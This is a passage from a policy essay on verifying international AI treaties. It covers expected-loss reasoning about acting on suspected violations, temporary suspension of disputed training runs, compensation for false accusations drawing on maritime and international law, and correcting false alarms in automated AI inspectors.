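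The decision rule can put a value on waiting. Suppose a finding has a 50 per cent chance of being a real violation, and a month's review would give the right answer nine times in ten. If the violation is real and a breakout takes 12 months, a month's delay loses about 8 of the 100 at stake. The expected loss is 200 from attacking at once, 50 from doing nothing, and about 29 from waiting for the review and attacking only if it confirms the violation. Most of that 29 comes from the remaining chance of attacking an innocent state.

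An immediate attack is better only when the evidence is already strong and delay would do serious harm. At 90 per cent certainty, attacking immediately would be better if waiting a month meant losing more than about a third of what was at stake, for instance because State B was about to finish the model and copy it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues have this situation in mind, but a false alarm could also look urgent.

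### Temporary measures

State A could avoid much of this dilemma if State B paused the disputed work during the review. A training run is easy to pause because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save.

The pause still costs an innocent developer money. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a unit of 300 chips costs about $9.4 million. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $190,000, or nearly $130 million for a fleet of 200,000 chips. Lost business could cost more, since customers may not wait for a delayed model. A suspension should therefore cover only the disputed workload and leave the chips free for other permitted work.

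A month's suspension also prevents only that month's harm, so it needs stronger evidence than the table suggests. At the start of Gan's pause, it would prevent harm of about 8. If a mistaken suspension does harm of 5, suspending would make sense above a 38 per cent chance of a violation. Two years later, a month's head start would do harm of about 18, and the threshold would fall to 22 per cent. Suspension does not help if State B has already copied the finished model or is training at a site nobody has found.

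The MIRI draft contains parts of such a procedure. The technical staff can pause a monitored run that shows worrying capabilities, and a party that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it. Neither rule clearly covers a run whose size is in dispute. The draft also lets the head of the technical staff tighten the treaty's limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Suspensions could expire the same way, so State A would have to produce new evidence to extend one.

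International law sets similar limits on states that respond to a wrong without going to court. The International Law Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* explains that State A may temporarily withhold something it owes State B, such as trade access under another treaty, to make State B comply. State A must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must not involve force. A state that relies on its own assessment acts "at its own risk", and if it has misjudged the facts, it may itself have broken the law. Article XII of the MIRI draft moves much of that risk to the accused, who could suffer an attack based on a mistake and have no right to respond.

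A court can order provisional measures before it rules, but a great power may ignore the order. In March 2022, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued them.

State A might also seek suspensions just to slow a competitor down. English courts face a similar problem with interim injunctions, and usually require the applicant to promise to cover the other side's losses if the order proves unjustified. An AI agreement could require the same promise, and could also require State A to pause a comparable amount of its own work until the suspension ends.

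### Repairing a false alarm

Suppose the review shows that State B's software mislabelled the three files and that the adjustment was legal. Lifting the suspension would not restore State B's reputation or its lost income.

State A should withdraw the accusation as publicly as it made it and say that the charge was wrong, because merely dropping the matter would leave State B under suspicion. Arms control offers few precedents for this. The United States has never withdrawn the yellow rain charge, and it did not apologise for the search of the *Yinhe*. Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft require neither a withdrawal nor compensation. If the council finds that an attack was unjustified, it can restrict or sanction the attacker, but that would not replace the victim's data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes a little closer, since its council can consider charging an accuser for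 an abusive inspection request, but an honest mistake is not an abuse.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/16/EC* (2009) requires port inspectors to detain ships with clearly hazardous defects. It entitles the owner to compensation for undue detention, but the owner must prove that the detention was undue. Under the UK government's *Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2011*, an arbitrator must award compensation, paid by the government, if the owner proves that the inspector's opinion had no valid basis and that the detention had no reasonable grounds.

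That rule would seldom help a developer whom an AI inspector had wrongly flagged. If the inspector had done well in trials, its flag and a supporting review would usually give State A reasonable grounds for a suspension, even if both turned out to be wrong. The law of the sea is more generous to foreign vessels that warships board on suspicion of certain offences. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the vessel is due compensation for any loss, unless its own acts justified the suspicion. This rule would suit an AI agreement better, because State A would pay for reasonable mistakes too. The exception would matter for the three files, since State B's own software had mislabelled them.

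Compensation can also restore deterrence. In an earlier example, State B cheated for a gain of 30 because it had a 50 per cent chance of a penalty of 100 if it cheated and a 25 per cent chance if it complied. If State A fully compensated every compliant party it had punished, complying would leave State B no worse off, while cheating would leave it 20 worse off on average. State B would still do better by complying even if reviewers cleared and compensated only half of the wrongly punished parties. The scheme fails if guilty states can also win compensation, so the review that clears a party needs to be more accurate than the one that condemned it.

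Engineers also have to fix whatever caused the false alarm. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that at first had no power to enforce anything. On its first day, it mistook a star-rating field, which about ten data sources legitimately repeated, for a sign of fabricated text. The developers narrowed the rule that day and checked that the monitor still caught all six test violations and passed all four innocent cases. It then raised no flags for 26 days. The procedure is sensible, but 26 days without a flag is thin evidence, since it is compatible with a false alarm on as many as one day in nine.

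A fix may also remove fewer false alarms than engineers expect. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) traces about 90 per cent of the false alarms in a system monitoring access to cloud computers to staff travelling abroad, automated software deployment and maintenance outside working hours. Advance notice of travel and special treatment for the other two causes lowered the false alarm rate from 6.7 to 4.1 per cent, so most of the false alarms remained.

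Violators can also exploit such exceptions to avoid detection, just as they could exploit reviewers' habit of dismissing familiar anomalies. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions written to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each exception in an AI inspector should therefore have an expiry date, and engineers should test it against disguised violations before renewing it. They should also rerun the corrected inspector on past cases, because the same fault may have contributed to a wrong verdict against someone else.

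Finally, the technical staff should keep a record of every accusation, its outcome and the cause of any mistake. Both states could see the full record, but the public would see only the totals, so that publishing the system's weaknesses did not help anyone evade detection. The totals have to include unresolved cases. If State A had made 40 accusations, of which reviewers confirmed 10, rejected 10 and could not settle 20, between 25 and 75 per cent of its accusations were wrong. State A could quote the lower figure and State B the higher one, but neither could use the record to rule out the other's figure.
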